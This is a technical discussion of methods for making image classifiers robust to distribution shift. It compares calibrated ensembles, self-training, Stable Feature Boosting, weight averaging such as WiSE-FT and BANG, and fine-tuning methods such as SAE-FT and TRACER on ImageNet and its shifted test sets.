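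Noisy labels can also make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained classifiers on coloured digits and on satellite images, varying the number of wrong labels. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. On the satellite images, stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels restored the positive relation. Unreliable training labels are therefore a reason to worry more about how the standard model performs on shifted data.

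The main risk with the calibrated ensemble is that it could be less accurate than the robust model on some shifted images even when it is more accurate on average. Suppose a feature is reversed in 10% of the shifted images. If the ensemble is 2 points more accurate than the robust model on the other 90% and 7 points less accurate on the reversed 10%, it is still 1.1 points more accurate overall. With X-rays, the 10% could be patients with a particular condition. Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

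The good results on natural shifts are weak evidence about cases where a misleading feature reverses. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks contain no change in spurious features large enough to do harm, and so can't measure the benefit of avoiding those features. In their analysis, a benchmark that can measure this benefit should not show a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Complete reversals seem to be rare in natural test sets, partly because researchers have rarely collected test sets that would contain them.

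### Self-training on unlabelled familiar data

Xie and colleagues merge a standard and a robust model into a single network through self-training, which the rule against unlabelled data excludes. Their method, In-N-Out, starts with the two models described earlier. The standard model takes extra information, such as location, as input, while the robust model was pretrained to predict that information. They use the standard model to label the unlabelled ID data, then fine-tune the robust model on both these labels and the true ones.

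This method uses the standard model only on familiar data, where it is reliable, and the final network never takes the extra information as input. On Landcover, 150,000 unlabelled examples raised the robust model's accuracy on familiar data from 72.5% to 77.4%, while a model trained on ten times as many true labels reached 80.5%.

Kumar and colleagues compared their ensemble with this method on the three datasets that Xie and colleagues had used, starting from the same standard and robust models:

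| Test | Self-training, ID | Calibrated ensemble, ID | Self-training, OOD | Calibrated ensemble, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 95.3% | **95.6%** | 90.6% | **91.3%** |
| Landcover | 77.0% | **77.2%** | **61.0%** | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 93.1% | **94.5%** | **78.7%** | 77.6% |

The ensemble is ahead in four of the six comparisons and nearly tied in a fifth. Self-training leads by a full point only on CelebA's OOD data, where the uncertainty is about as large as the difference. A user who already has two trained models therefore seems to lose little accuracy by skipping this kind of self-training, though the ensemble has to run two networks while In-N-Out runs one.

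The comparison is limited to self-training on ID data, though. Xie and colleagues also tried a further round in which the finished network labelled all the unlabelled data, including data from the shifted distribution, and trained on those labels. This added 1.0 points of OOD accuracy on CelebA, 0.2 on Cropland and 1.1 on Landcover. Kumar and colleagues left this version out because it uses OOD data. They note that someone with such data could also start the extra round from the ensemble.

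The ensemble also used some unlabelled OOD data in these tests, to pretrain its robust model. To see how much this matters, Xie and colleagues repeated the pretraining on Landcover with less data. OOD accuracy was 57.7% with unlabelled data from familiar regions only and 59.8% with data from both familiar and new regions. On Cropland, where the new regions are neighbouring states rather than another continent, they found no significant difference.

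### Relearning a reversed feature

On natural shifts, unlabelled OOD data seems to add a point or two of accuracy. It could add far more when a feature's relationship to the label reverses, because it can reveal the reversal. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this case, Stable Feature Boosting, which uses the robust model to label shifted data. In-N-Out instead has the standard model label familiar data.

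It divides a network's features into stable ones, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and unstable ones, whose relation changes. A classifier that uses only the stable features plays the part of the robust model. When unlabelled images arrive from a new domain, the method adapts to them in four steps:

1. Run the stable classifier on the new images and treat its predictions as provisional labels, known as pseudo-labels.
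2. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct its probabilities for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
4. Add the logits of the stable classifier and the corrected one, with the usual adjustment for unequal class frequencies.

The new classifier has to use only the unstable features. If it could also use the stable ones, it would reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly and learn nothing.

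The correction in step 3 is simple for two classes, 0 and 1. Let $u$ be the unstable feature and $\hat y$ the pseudo-label, and suppose the pseudo-labels are right on a fraction $a_0$ of class 0 and $a_1$ of class 1. A pseudo-label of 1 is either a correct label for class 1 or a mistake on class 0, so

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid u) = a_1\,P(y=1 \mid u) + (1-a_0)\,\bigl(1 - P(y=1 \mid u)\bigr).$$

Solving for the unknown probability gives

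$$P(y=1 \mid u) = \frac{P(\hat y = 1 \mid u) + a_0 - 1}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}.$$

This works only if the pseudo-labels' error rates don't depend on $u$, so the two kinds of feature must again be independent given the label. The method estimates $a_0$ and $a_1$ from the stable classifier's probabilities, without true labels, so this classifier must also be calibrated.

Take a set of coloured digits in which the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Suppose that red usually meant "high" in training, but only 10% of red digits are high in the new domain. The shape of the digit gives the right answer 75% of the time in both. Among the red digits, the pseudo-labels will then be "high" for $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 30\%$. The correction turns this into $(0.30 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5 = 10\%$, which is the true figure. (The actual method uses probabilities as pseudo-labels where this example uses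 firm ones, but the correction is the same.)

If a red digit's shape gives a 75% probability of "high", combining that with the 10% from its colour lowers the probability to 25%, so the prediction changes to "low". No average of a standard and a robust model could predict "low" here. The standard model would predict "high" because of the colour and the robust model would predict "high" because of the shape, so every weighting of the two would too.

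Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on ColorMNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape in training but misleads in the test domain. Because some labels are wrong, a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate.

| Classifier | Test accuracy on ColorMNIST |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.9% |
| Stable classifier, before adapting | 70.6% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adapting | **88.1%** |
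| Trained on labelled test-domain data | 89.9% |

Adapting adds 17.5 points and comes within two points of a classifier that had the true labels. In theory, the robust model only needs to be more accurate than chance for this to work, although a weaker model needs more unlabelled images.

The benefit of pseudo-labels depends on which model supplies them. In a simulation with a reversed feature, a classifier from ordinary training scored 9.9%. Training it further on its own pseudo-labels left it at 9.9%, because those labels contained the same mistake. Stable Feature Boosting improved from 74.7% to 89.2% on the same data. It also improved from 74.9% to 88.6% in another simulation, where the stable and unstable features were not independent given the label, so the independence condition may be stricter than necessary.

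The gains are smaller on more realistic images. PACS holds photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and each style in turn serves as the new domain. Adapting raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points on each style. Camelyon17 is the set of tissue slides where Teney and colleagues saw ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions. Eastwood and colleagues found that all methods performed about equally well on it once properly tuned.

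The method also needs much more than two finished classifiers and 500 labelled images. It needs training data from several domains, because it can identify stable features only by comparing domains. It needs a batch of images from the new domain before it can adapt, so it can't help with the first ones to arrive. Its robust model also has to stay calibrated after the shift. On Waterbirds, Kumar and colleagues' robust model still had an OOD calibration error of 5.5% after ID calibration.

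Relearning also fits the classifier to the new domain as a whole. If the background misleads in one tenth of the images and helps in the rest, the new classifier will learn to rely on it and will still misclassify some of that tenth. Unlabelled data can therefore expose a feature that reverses across a whole hospital or camera site, but not one that reverses only for a small group within it, unless the network has another feature that distinguishes the group.

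## The methods side by side on ImageNet and its shifted versions

Researchers have tested each kind of combination using CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Three shifted test sets appear in all their results: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, the mean over the three shifted sets, and the same mean for the fine-tuned model alone. Zero-shot CLIP scores 68.3% on ImageNet and averages 62.6% on the shifted sets.

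| Combination | Results from | ImageNet (ID) | Shifted sets | Fine-tuned model alone, shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Kumar and colleagues | 82.1% | 67.6% | 54.8% |
| ID-calibrated ensemble | Kumar and colleagues | 82.0% | 67.8% | 54.8% |
| Tuned ensemble | Kumar and colleagues | 82.3% | 60.7% | 54.8% |
| Tuned ensemble | Zhu and colleagues | 82.2% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Tuned parameter average | Zhu and colleagues | 82.5% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
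| Per-image weights (VRF) | Zhu and colleagues | 82.3% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Equal parameter average (WiSE-FT) | Lin and colleagues, quoting Wortsman and colleagues | 81.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| BANG | Lin and colleagues | 81.6% | **69.2%** | 62.3% |

All the combinations beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, and all except the first tuned ensemble beat the zero-shot model under shift. Of the combinations, WiSE-FT and BANG have the highest scores on the shifted sets and the lowest on ImageNet. BANG's own fine-tuned model reaches 82.9% on ImageNet when trained with mixup and label smoothing, and averaging it with zero-shot CLIP lowers its accuracy by 1.3 points.

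### The same method with a different fine-tuned model

The results come from different fine-tuned models, which affects the scores by more than most of the gaps in the table. The tuned ensemble of Zhu and colleagues uses a weight of 0.5, so it is the same method as the plain ensemble of Kumar and colleagues. It scores 66.4% on the shifted sets, 1.2 points below the 67.6% that Kumar and colleagues report. We therefore can't tell from the 0.1-point gap between the calibrated ensemble and VRF which is better.

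The better average includes the worse fine-tuned model. Confidence may explain this, because a weak model with low confidence may do less harm to an average than a stronger one that makes wrong predictions with high confidence. The fine-tuned model in Kumar and colleagues' experiments was nearly calibrated from the start, with an ECE of 2.2% on ImageNet and 7.9% on ImageNet-R. Zhu and colleagues followed the recipe of Wortsman and colleagues, which produced the overconfident model that Lin and colleagues studied.

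Comparing each method with the plain average in its own paper reduces this problem. On the shifted sets, calibration added 0.2 points and VRF added 1.5. VRF looks much better, but calibration had little to correct in an already nearly calibrated model and might do more for an overconfident one. Zhu and colleagues' main experiments compare VRF only with uncalibrated averages, so they don't show how much of its gain calibration alone would provide. Testing this would need only the two existing models and a few hundred labelled ImageNet photos.

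Differences between fine-tuned models come mostly from the training recipe rather than random variation between runs. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned this version of CLIP three times with the same recipe, and average accuracy over five shifted sets had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points. Across papers, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning ranges from 52.4% to 71.3% on ImageNet-R, but only from 81.3% to 82.8% on ImageNet itself.

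The choice of test sets also affects the ranking. Adding ImageNet-A and ObjectNet widens BANG's lead over VRF from 1.3 points to 3.1 and WiSE-FT's from 0.6 to 1.2, mostly because of ImageNet-A.

### Where the mixing weight came from

The two ordinary parameter averages in the table differ mainly in their mixing weights. WiSE-FT uses 0.5, while Zhu and colleagues chose their weight by ID validation accuracy. Their scores match those for a weight of about 0.7 in Wortsman and colleagues' results. Compared with WiSE-FT, the tuned average scores 0.8 points higher on ImageNet and 1.9 points lower on the shifted sets. Nearly all the loss is on renditions (3.6 points) and sketches (2.3 points), and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is slightly higher. The weight probably accounts for most of the loss, but the fine-tuned model alone also scores half a point lower on the shifted sets in Zhu and colleagues' paper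 than in Wortsman and colleagues'.

Even the weight of 0.5 isn't entirely independent of these tests, because Wortsman and colleagues recommended it in the same paper that reports how different weights perform on them. It is still a fixed default, whereas *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* chose its weight for fashion image retrieval using the test benchmarks.

For parameter averages of CLIP on ImageNet, choosing the best single weight this way would add 2.9 points over the five shifted sets compared with the ID-tuned weight, which is more than BANG's whole improvement over WiSE-FT. A score obtained this way is too optimistic an estimate for an unknown shift, and comparing it with the score of a method tuned only on ID data is unfair.

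Sometimes ID data would lead to much the same choice of weight. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* compares equal weights with the best weight on two datasets where zero-shot CLIP is poor. On FMoW, which contains satellite images, changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 raised ID accuracy from 61.5% to 69.2% and accuracy on the worst shifted group from 40.3% to 42.1%. On the wildlife photos of iWildCam, changing it from 0.5 to 0.8 raised macro F1 from 38.6 to 44.8 for familiar cameras and from 30.8 to 33.1 for new ones. Validation accuracy is a useful guide in such cases because the fine-tuned model is better on both familiar and shifted data.

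### Running costs

Every output ensemble, including VRF, runs two networks on each image, while WiSE-FT and BANG run only one. Running the ensemble's two networks in parallel avoids most of the delay but not the extra computation or storage.

VRF's search of its failure set adds little time, but the set also takes up storage. The features of all the ImageNet training images take up about 2.5 GB, so a failure set of 400,000 images would need roughly 0.8 GB. On a server this is minor compared with the second network, though it could matter on a phone.

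Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another model's outputs, could remove the need to run a second network. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* distilled a WiSE-FT average. An output ensemble could also serve as the teacher, but with only ID data, the student would be trained on the ensemble's outputs for familiar images alone, and the ensemble's behaviour on sketches would have to carry over without any examples.

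A related experiment suggests that some of it does. *TRACER* fine-tunes CLIP while training it to imitate the zero-shot model on ImageNet photos. Average accuracy over ImageNet-A and the three shifted sets in the table rose from 57.1% to 59.6%, about the same as the zero-shot model's 59.5%. WiSE-FT scored much higher on the same four sets, at 64.4%, but with a different training recipe.

### Getting both accuracies from one fine-tuned network

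Three methods from 2026 change the fine-tuning itself and produce a single network. The next table covers the same tests as before and includes each paper's results for ordinary fine-tuning, because the starting points differ.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Shifted sets | Ordinary fine-tuning, ID | Ordinary fine-tuning, shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 68.6% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| TRACER | 82.8% | 69.0% | 82.8% | 63.0% |
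| Simplicity regularisation (Zhang and colleagues) | 82.2% | 62.0% | 81.4% | 60.6% |

SAE-FT and TRACER are about as accurate as the best combinations on shifted data, and roughly one percentage point more accurate than WiSE-FT or BANG on ImageNet. BANG is still more accurate on ImageNet-A, at 58.2% compared with 54.7% for TRACER and 52.6% for SAE-FT.

SAE-FT, the method of *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, restricts which visual features fine-tuning can change. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses CLIP's representation of an image using a few features from a large dictionary, here 16 of 2,048. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Zero-shot CLIP might mistake a fire truck for a pickup truck, and SAE-FT can correct this by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint".

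Let $\Delta r$ be the change in CLIP's description of an image since fine-tuning began, and $\Delta s$ the change in its dictionary features. Write $s_k$ for the current strength of feature $k$, $s_k^0$ for its strength in the zero-shot model, and $p$ for the size of the dictionary. SAE-FT adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r - D\,\Delta s\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|.$$

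The matrix $D$ turns dictionary features back into a CLIP description, so the first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalty discourages turning on features that were off for that image in the zero-shot model. Changing the strength of features that were already on adds no penalty.

By the paper's measure, ordinary fine-tuning keeps 19% of the zero-shot model's active features, WiSE-FT keeps 43%, and SAE-FT keeps 78%. But the dictionary adds little accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions, where a plain penalty on $\|\Delta r\|^2$ scores 82.8% and 68.5%, both within 0.1 points of SAE-FT. The dictionary seems more useful when CLIP has more to learn. On iWildCam, SAE-FT scores 38.1 at new cameras and the plain penalty scores 34.7, though the uncertainty in SAE-FT's score is 1.6.

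The success of the plain penalty is still notable because Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging worked better than penalizing changes to the parameters. The TRACER paper also tested a parameter penalty, which raised accuracy on the three shifted sets by only 0.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping the network's image descriptions close to the original may matter more than keeping its parameters close, although the two penalties come from different papers and may have differed in strength.

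TRACER trains the network to imitate a teacher while it learns the task. Suppose first that the teacher is the unchanged zero-shot model and the image encoder is linear. Let $W_0$ be the pretrained parameters, $W_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the parameters that ordinary fine-tuning would reach, and $\lambda$ the strength of the imitation term. The paper's solution can be rewritten as

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,W_0 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W_{\mathrm{ft}}.$$

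This is a parameter average with a mixing weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ gives WiSE-FT with equal weights. Real networks aren't linear, and imitating the zero-shot model was much less effective in practice than WiSE-FT.

A fixed teacher also keeps the network away from the best solution for the task. The common alternative is a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the network's recent ones, but this teacher ends up too close to the network to restrain it. TRACER's teacher averages the parameters over the whole training run, giving extra weight to the beginning and the end. By the end of training, the first and last tenths of the run each have about 20% of the weight. The early parameters continue to pull the network towards what CLIP learned before fine-tuning.

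TRACER's advantage over CaRot, an earlier method that uses a running-average teacher, depends on the network. On the larger ViT-L/14, TRACER's average accuracy over five shifted sets was 1.2 points higher. On the older ResNet-50, the difference was only 0.02 points.

Simplicity regularisation penalises functions that change in complicated ways between training images. Zhang and colleagues blend two images in varying proportions and fit a polynomial to the network's outputs along the way. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of the degree-$k$ term, the penalty is

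$$\sum_k k\,|c_k|.$$

Coefficients of 0.3 for degree 1 and 0.1 for degree 2 give a penalty of 0.5, and swapping them raises it to 0.7. The method therefore favours outputs that change steadily from one image to the other. It improved accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, but its 62.0% on the three shared sets is below the zero-shot model's 62.6%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the penalty can fail when a simple feature is easy to exploit but generalises poorly, as a spurious background cue might.

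These methods lengthen training without making the finished model slower to run. SAE-FT needs about 70 minutes of preparation on top of some 18 hours of fine-tuning for ten passes through ImageNet. On a faster processor, TRACER raises the time per pass from 16 to 22 minutes. For a model that will classify millions of images, this one-time addition is likely to take much less computation than running a second network.

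### Whether averaging still helps

Better fine-tuning and averaging can be combined. Simplicity regularisation benefits from averaging: Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of their fine-tuned network with those of zero-shot CLIP, and got a better trade-off across the range of mixing weights than with an ordinary fine-tuned network. Averaging also adds 6.9 points on the three shifted sets to BANG's fine-tuned model.

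SAE-FT's published results are for the fine-tuned network alone. Averaging it with zero-shot CLIP may help less, because the network already stays close to zero-shot CLIP and the penalty's strength works much like a mixing weight. Raising the overall penalty strength from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised accuracy on the three shifted sets from 68.4% to 68.6%. TRACER's main results are also for a single network. Its calibration error under shift is 7.3%, about half that of a model fine-tuned by training the last layer first and then the whole network, so it would be a promising model to average equally with zero-shot CLIP.

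Averaging also remains useful with a newer pretrained model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* includes a test on SigLIP2, a more recent image-text model, with the best setting for each method:

| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (ID) | Three shifted sets | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 78.5% | 77.3% | **91.7%** |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8% | 68.2% | 75.1% |
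| WiSE-FT | 84.8% | 78.3% | 89.5% |
| SAE-FT | **85.3%** | **78.6%** | 90.2% |

WiSE-FT beats the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on the shifted average, and SAE-FT is slightly better on both. But the zero-shot model is more accurate than either on renditions.
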